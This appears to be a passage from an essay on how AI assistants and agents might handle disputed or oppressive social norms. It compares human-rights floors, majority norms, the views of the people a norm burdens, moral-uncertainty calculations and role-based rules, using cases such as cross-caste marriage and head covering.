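Before a woman starts using myPlan, the app advises her not to share passwords or use it on a device her partner can get into. She also sets a four-digit code. A general chatbot could give the same advice at the start of a sensitive conversation and offer to keep no record of it. These measures help against a partner who glances at an unlocked phone, but they do little against one who demands the code, and refusing to hand it over may make him more suspicious.

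Another way round the problem is to help a friend of the abused woman instead. Researchers have also tested whether myPlan makes such friends more confident and better at helping. A friend whose own phone is safe could look up the law, find a shelter and pass on the answers in person. This works only if the woman has such a friend and the friend keeps the secret.

Asking about circumstances makes the exposure worse, because the answers are often the most dangerous part of the record. myPlan reduces this risk by immediately giving every user a general safety plan, and only then inviting her to answer questions that tailor it. A woman who is afraid to answer still has a useful plan. A chatbot could likewise name the main dangers and a few precautions before asking anything. But the general advice would sometimes be wrong for the user. "Go to the police" would have been poor advice for the couple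 in Bihar, because the police brought them back.

### Agents with nobody to ask

An agent can discover a risk halfway through a task, when its user is asleep or at work. Suppose the woman in Karnataka asks an assistant to book an appointment with a marriage registrar. The form requires a phone number for reminders, and the only one on file is her family's landline. If the assistant enters it, a clerk may tell her brothers about the wedding.

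Under OpenAI's 2025 document, the assistant and the user in such situations should agree beforehand on what the assistant may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. The assistant should prefer steps that are easy to reverse. It must not exceed what they agreed, even when that seems to be in the user's interest. In OpenAI's example, the assistant may advise a user who is having difficulties with a peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative. By the same rule, an assistant that thought a user's brother might be persuaded could not write to him on its own initiative.

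These rules work only if the agent recognises the risk. Entering a phone number looks routine, and OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial steps may teach them to approve everything automatically. The agent could instead ask one question at the start: "Is there anyone who mustn't find out about this?" The answer would apply to the registrar's form, the wedding photographs, a shared calendar and a joint bank statement.

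If the agent discovers the problem later and can't reach her, it should leave the form unfinished. She can usually book another appointment, but if a clerk tells her brothers, she can't undo it. This default is wrong when the delay would also do irreversible harm, for instance if the couple have to leave town the next day. The agent should therefore ask her about deadlines before it starts.

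## What should a system do when people disagree about whether a norm is oppressive?

An assistant that books a registrar for the woman in Karnataka and hides the appointment from her brothers has taken her side. The brothers probably don't see marriage within the caste as oppressive, and one of them may use the same assistant. A developer can count penalties as drawbacks and leave the choice to the user, but still needs another way to decide how much weight the brothers' view deserves, because both policies depend on someone having already judged the norm.

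When people disagree about whether a norm is oppressive, a developer could apply a fixed minimum standard of human rights, follow the local majority, give most weight to the people the norm burdens, weigh competing moral views by their credibility, or choose an answer based on the system's task.

### Okin and Abu-Lughod

Political theorists debated such disagreements in the 1990s, when minority groups in liberal democracies were seeking special rights to protect their ways of life. The philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought these rights could harm women inside the groups. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), she recalls a bitter French controversy of the late 1980s over whether girls of North African descent could wear headscarves at school. Defenders of secular education ended up allied with some feminists and with far-right nationalists, while much of the left called for flexibility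 and respect for diversity.

Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, argues that defenders of group rights overlook power differences within groups and what happens at home. Some of these defenders, such as the philosopher Will Kymlicka, are less willing to defend groups that restrict or discriminate against their own members. Okin replies that looking for formal, public restrictions isn't enough, because children learn their roles in the household. Customs about marriage, divorce and inheritance also affect women's lives more than men's, so women bear most of the consequences when a state protects "culture". She adds that male elites around the world say "But this is our culture" in response to criticism.

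In *Do Muslim Women Really Need Saving?* (2002), the anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod questions how confidently outsiders judge other people's norms. She wrote it after the American government had presented its war in Afghanistan partly as a fight for women's rights. She points out that Pashtun women wore the burqa before the Taliban forced it on everyone, and that many people saw it as liberating because it let women leave home while keeping apart from unrelated men. A street vendor among the Afghan refugees in Pakistan said the others would tease her if she wore one, because burqas were for "good women" who stayed at home. A surgeon, Suheila Siddiqi, refused the Taliban's burqa but still covered her hair with a scarf.

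Abu-Lughod concludes that nobody should take veiling as proof that a woman lacks agency, though she objects to states that impose it. She also rejects the relativist answer that other people's customs are none of our business, and asks outsiders to support those within a community who are trying to improve women's lives. She opposes "saving" women because a rescuer has to decide what kind of life they should have instead.

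Okin and Abu-Lughod both oppose the oppression of women, but they disagree about how an outsider can recognise it. Okin applies a general standard, that women should be able to live lives as fulfilling and as freely chosen as men's. Abu-Lughod doubts that every woman values freedom most, and suggests that some may care more about a close family or a godly life. A developer who worries mainly about entrenchment will find Okin more persuasive. Abu-Lughod's warning applies to a developer who is so sure a norm is oppressive that their system pushes women into changes they didn't ask for and whose consequences they will bear.

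### A floor of human rights

Under this proposal, the developer lists protections that no custom can override, such as freedom from violence and an adult's right to choose or refuse a spouse. The system condemns norms that violate these protections and leaves other matters to local custom or the user.

Okin supports such a standard by citing the programme of the 1995 United Nations conference on women in Beijing. The programme made protecting human rights a duty of every state, whatever its cultural system, and called on states to eliminate customary practices that violate women's rights. She takes this as evidence that thousands of activists in poorer countries also wanted an end to cultural excuses for such practices. If so, it would be wrong to dismiss the floor as purely Western.

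The floor of basic rights settles the case of honour killing but not that of headscarves, where one person may appeal to sexual equality and another to religious freedom. Most lists of rights include both. A longer list would settle more cases, but people would also disagree more about what belongs on it, which is the problem the floor was supposed to avoid.

The main risk of a minimum standard, such as a rule against violence and forced marriage, is recklessness. The Beijing programme sets out duties for states, which can send police. A system that turns the same right into advice for a 23-year-old may tell her to use it when nobody will protect her. The standard can also entrench norms that fall just short of what it prohibits. For example, it would not stop a chatbot from setting lower salary targets for women.

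### The local majority

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, give a reason to let communities set the standard in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They define norms by enforcement, so behaviour is normative when people conventionally approve of it, or disapprove of the alternative, even among strangers. They think a society can hold together without shared values because norms, courts and legislatures keep disagreements from getting out of hand. On this view, an AI that imposed one group's values on everyone could do more harm than good.

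They propose that one company supply a base model with fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and app developers would then adapt copies of it, so a comedy-writing assistant in a religiously conservative country would have different standards from one in a liberal country. The copies could keep learning from how community members react to the assistant and to each other.

Leibo and colleagues write that there is "no neat mapping" from what is appropriate to what is morally good, and mention that people once considered slavery appropriate. They also cite research showing that thankless tasks fall disproportionately on women, who volunteer for them more often than men and accept more often when asked. They don't claim that the majority is right, and by their account a developer can't use the theory to decide whether a norm is just.

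A system that follows prevailing norms risks entrenching oppressive ones. Leibo and colleagues mention Rosa Parks as someone who broke a norm to weaken it. An assistant that had learned the prevailing standards of Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955 would have advised her to give up her seat on the bus. Such an assistant may not even follow the majority, because it learns most from the people who react most. In a family group chat, those people could be the two brothers. Public reactions can also hide private disagreement, as they did in Riyadh.

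Leibo and colleagues hope that users will leave communities whose standards they dislike and so pressure those communities to improve. But they acknowledge that people with close ties may lose too much by leaving. In the Karnataka case, the woman's brothers would punish her for leaving.

It is also unclear which majority should count. Most families in her town may favour marriage within the caste, but her state's elected legislature has passed a law to protect couples who marry outside it. Using a larger majority can cause recklessness instead. For example, an assistant tuned to the attitudes of young professionals in Bengaluru, the state capital, might advise her as if her family shared them.

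### The people who bear the burden

A system could instead give most weight to the views of the people a norm restricts. The developer would consult them about what the system should say and which options it should offer, and would not let a community's leaders answer for them. In *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh says she thinks that the self-appointed leaders of minority cultures, almost all of them men, should not be the only spokesmen.

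This proposal weights each person's vote by how much they have at stake, which gives it an advantage over simple voting when a minority loses more than the majority gains. Suppose that 90 people gain 1 each from a norm and ten lose 20 each (invented figures). The norm wins a simple vote by 90 to 10, although the ten lose a total of 200 and the others gain only 90. Weighting the votes reverses the result, to 200 to 90 against the norm.

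But people who live under a norm may accept it because it has shaped them. Parekh reports that Okin expects some cultures to teach women a low view of themselves, so consulting them might only confirm the norm. Okin proposed seeking out younger women who had not been co-opted. In *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, the literary theorist Homi Bhabha objects that setting younger women against older ones "smacks just a little" of divide and rule. The objection has some force, because a developer who consults only women likely to reject a norm has decided the question beforehand. A developer who ignores older women also loses their knowledge of the harms of defiance, which Khader thinks outsiders have trouble seeing.

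The people who bear a norm's burden may also disagree with one another. Abu-Lughod reports that at a 2001 conference in Bonn on rebuilding Afghanistan, one women's organisation rejected any compromise with Islamic government, while most of the women activists wanted reform to start from Islam. A system that consulted only that organisation would have recommended an approach that most of the others rejected.

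Identifying the burdened group can be difficult too. The sociologist Saskia Sassen notes in *Culture Beyond Gender* (Sassen, 1999) that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the society around them. She thinks recognising this could help fight norms that oppress women within the group. A Muslim woman in Europe might face her father's anger if she takes off her headscarf and an employer's hostility if she keeps it on. A chatbot that asks only about her father will miss the pressure from her employer.

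The proposal can therefore lead to either error. It risks entrenchment if the people consulted have given up hope of anything better, and recklessness if those who can afford to defy the norm speak for those who can't. It also can't replace a question to the user, who may not share the group's view.

### Weighing moral views

The proposals so far require the developer to choose whose judgment counts. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty instead treat competing moral theories more like competing forecasts. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) credits Kyle Bogosian with first discussing this idea for AI, in 2017.

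The best-known method is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. As *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) sets it out, each theory T gives each action a a score for how choiceworthy it is, CW(a), and the system has a credence C in each theory, a number from 0 to 1 for how plausible it finds the theory. If the theories' scores are comparable, the overall score of an action is

Σ C(T) × CW(a)

where the sum runs over the theories. The system picks the action with the highest total.

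Suppose the woman in Karnataka asks an assistant to book a registrar. Booking scores 10 on a view based on individual rights and −6 on a view based on family authority, while refusing scores 0 on every view. If the assistant has a credence of 0.6 in the rights view and 0.4 in the family view, booking has an expected score of 6 − 2.4 = 3.6, so it makes the booking. If the credences are 0.2 and 0.8, the expected score is 2 − 4.8 = −2.8, so it refuses. The assistant books when its credence in the rights view is above 0.375.

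The result then depends on where the credences come from. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, use them to represent the share of people who support each theory, which makes the calculation close to majority rule. If only 20 per cent of the town supports the rights view, that view can win only if it assigns high enough scores. A developer could instead set the credences by judging each theory's arguments, but would then need to defend those judgments to people who disagree.

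The size of the scores matters as much as the credences. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) warns that a theory with a very low credence can determine the decision if it assigns very high stakes. Suppose the system gives a credence of 0.01 to the view that a marriage across caste pollutes the family for generations, and the booking scores −1,000 on that view. With credences of 0.59 and 0.4 in the other views, booking scores 5.9 − 2.4 − 10 = −6.5, so a view that the system considers 99 per cent likely to be wrong has stopped the marriage. An extreme theory on the other side could just as easily make the system reckless.

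A "moral parliament" limits this problem. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes an AI that simulates delegates for each moral theory, with more delegates for the theories that seem more likely to be true. The delegates deliberate, negotiate and vote. A theory with a credence of 0.01 gets one delegate in 100, however high the stakes are according to that theory. But that delegate could still trade votes on other matters for a ban on such marriages, so the outcome would depend a good deal on the bargaining rules.

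Szabo and Modgil add that credences should change with the situation. In their example, a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital can save either one unconscious patient or a store of insulin that many people may need if a military blockade continues. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict how long the blockade will last, so they argue that when it evaluates saving the insulin, it should give less weight to the theory that judges actions by their consequences.

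If the weights differ between actions, the system can choose one action even though another scores higher under every theory. Szabo and Modgil prove this for a broad class of methods. Suppose a theory about consequences scores a new legal-aid plan at 10 and waiting at 9, and a theory about duties scores them at 2 and 1. With equal credences, the plan scores 6 and waiting scores 5. But the plan's consequences are hard to predict, so the system lowers its credence in the first theory to 0.1 when it evaluates the plan. The plan now scores 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and waiting still scores 5, so the system waits.

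Szabo and Modgil don't consider this a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. But people usually know more about what happens to those who comply with an established norm than to those who defy it, so an adjustment for uncertainty could repeatedly favour compliance.

### Different rules for different jobs

Explaining a norm affects people less than enforcing it, so a developer could let the system explain disputed norms freely but require much stronger grounds before it acts on someone who hasn't agreed.

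Part of the case for this comes from Leibo and colleagues, who argue that what is appropriate depends on an actor's role, and that powerful organisations need to consider whether weaker parties see their actions as legitimate. Narayan's distinction between coercing women and giving them more options also supports it, and OpenAI's published rules likewise give an assistant more freedom to advise than to act.

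An assistant can respond to a family dispute about head covering without deciding whether the practice is oppressive. Suppose a father dislikes his adult daughter's decision to stop covering her hair. If he asks what his religious tradition teaches, the assistant can describe the range of opinion. If he asks how to talk to her, it can help him express his view without threats. If he wants help tracking her phone or going through her photographs to check whether she is wearing a scarf, it should refuse. The same rule applies to a secular father who wants to monitor a daughter who has started wearing one.

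However, refusing to help either side can leave the stronger side in control. Brothers who enforce a norm themselves don't need an assistant, while their sister may need one to find a lawyer or a flat. The rule should therefore distinguish between helping an adult run her own life and helping someone control another person's life. Some people will object that this distinction already favours the individual over the family, and they are right. The rule reduces the number of moral judgments a developer has to make but doesn't eliminate them.

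Giving information can also do harm. It can be reckless if it leaves out the penalties for breaking a norm, and it can act as a small penalty too. Leibo and colleagues point out that chatbots already sanction their users, for instance by challenging their premises. If a chatbot scolded everyone who asked about marrying across caste, it would help enforce the norm even if all it did was give information.

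### Four cases

The table shows what a system would tend to do if it followed only one of the five proposals. It leaves out accurate warnings about penalties because all five are compatible with them.

| Proposal | Coming out where homosexuality is a crime | Asking for a higher salary | Head covering in a family that disagrees | Marriage across caste lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights floor | Calls the law unjust, if the list covers sexual orientation | Supports equal pay, but says little about how to ask | Opposes force by either side | Supports the couple's right to marry |
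| Local majority | Tells him to conform | Follows the custom of the workplace | Depends on whether it counts the family, the town or the country | In most towns, favours marriage within the caste |
| People who bear the burden | Follows gay people in that country, who may put secrecy first | Helps her ask, using other women's experience | Follows the women who would wear it, who may disagree | Sides with the couple and others the norm excludes |
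| Weighted moral views | Usually protects him, but may not condemn the law | Helps her ask, since few views object | May be close to a tie | Depends on the credences and the scores |
| Role of the system | Informs him and never exposes him | Coaches her, and doesn't mark down applicants who ask | Explains the views, but won't monitor anyone | Helps the couple plan, but won't help relatives find them |

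The proposals agree more about what to do today than about whether the norm is just. In the first case, every proposal would have the assistant advise the boy not to come out this week if he could face execution. The majority's assistant would give this advice because it accepts the norm, while the others would give it to protect his life. Only the others would therefore have a reason to help him find a safe confidant or a way to leave.

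The salary case causes little trouble because few people openly defend the rule that women shouldn't ask for more pay. The remaining disputes are mostly factual, such as how a particular manager would react, and moral theories don't help settle them.

Head covering is a harder case. A grandmother may expect the scarf, a mother may have given it up and a 19-year-old daughter may want to start wearing it. A system can avoid a single verdict for the family by asking each woman what she wants for herself. This fails if the daughter is 11, because someone else will decide for her and her own view may be hard to separate from her parents'. The proposals based on roles and on the people affected are weakest in this case, and the rights floor helps only if someone uses force.

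The proposals differ most on marriage across caste. A system that followed the majority would steer the woman back to her own caste. Three of the other proposals would support her choice, and the weighted calculation could support or oppose it. The risk of violence makes the choice of proposal more important, because a system that accepts the brothers' standard might help them find her.

A developer can combine the proposals. It makes sense to start with the system's role, since much advice to an adult about her own life doesn't require deciding whether the norm is oppressive. A short list of rights can then rule out help with violence, confinement and surveillance, whatever a community thinks of them. Leibo and colleagues allow for such a list, because their base model has its own safeguards. The people a norm burdens can help decide which options the system mentions and how it describes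 them. Majority opinion can still help predict how others will react. Weighted moral views seem least suitable for live advice, because small changes in invented scores can reverse the answer. A developer could still use them to find out which assumptions a policy depends on.

### When the norm is also law

A law can support an oppressive norm, as when it punishes homosexuality, or oppose one, as in Karnataka. A law can also require what an earlier law banned. Abu-Lughod notes that Iran banned veiling earlier in the twentieth century, before it forced women to veil. A system that relied on the law to decide what is oppressive would have had to reverse its judgment about veiling.

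Legal backing raises the expected penalty for breaking a norm. In the running example, a 20 per cent risk of punishment by relatives makes breaking the norm worth 10 − 40 × 0.2 = 2. If there is also a 10 per cent risk that a court will impose an equally heavy penalty, the value falls to −2 and complying becomes the better choice under the cost model. The state can also search phones and stop people at the border, so moving to another city may protect someone from his family but not from the police.

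A law may deserve some weight beyond the penalties for breaking it. Leibo and colleagues argue that courts and legislatures let people who disagree live together, but only if the losing side usually accepts the result. This is a good reason to follow a tax law one dislikes, but a much weaker one when the people a law burdens can't vote, speak or go to court against it. Women under the Taliban had no such process, and a gay man who could face prison for saying he is gay can hardly campaign for repeal.

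For most users, the system can describe the law accurately, say how people enforce it, and add that a rule can be both legal and unjust. Helping someone break the law requires more care. Advice on keeping a relationship private carries little risk for other people, but arranging a secret meeting could expose everyone who attends. Even where the law protects the user, the system should check whether officials apply it, since they did not for the couple in Bihar.

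Governments may also try to make the system enforce the norm. Leibo and colleagues suggest a government could write rules into a model's instructions, such as a ban on defamatory speech. They also imagine a law requiring all chatbots to reprimand impolite users, which they find "relatively dystopian" in a liberal democracy. They mention the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that elected governments may legitimately try to change norms, as in campaigns against smoking, but only if nobody loses. Read strictly, that condition would protect many oppressive norms, because the people who benefit from a norm lose something when it ends.

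The same power could make a chatbot tell a gay teenager that he is a criminal, or report him. A company could obey, block the subject in that country, or refuse and risk losing access to the country. Blocking the subject would at least be better than reporting him. Leibo and colleagues recommend that developers disclose any norms they deliberately build into a system. This teenager would need to see the disclosure before he types anything, because his question may be used as evidence against him.
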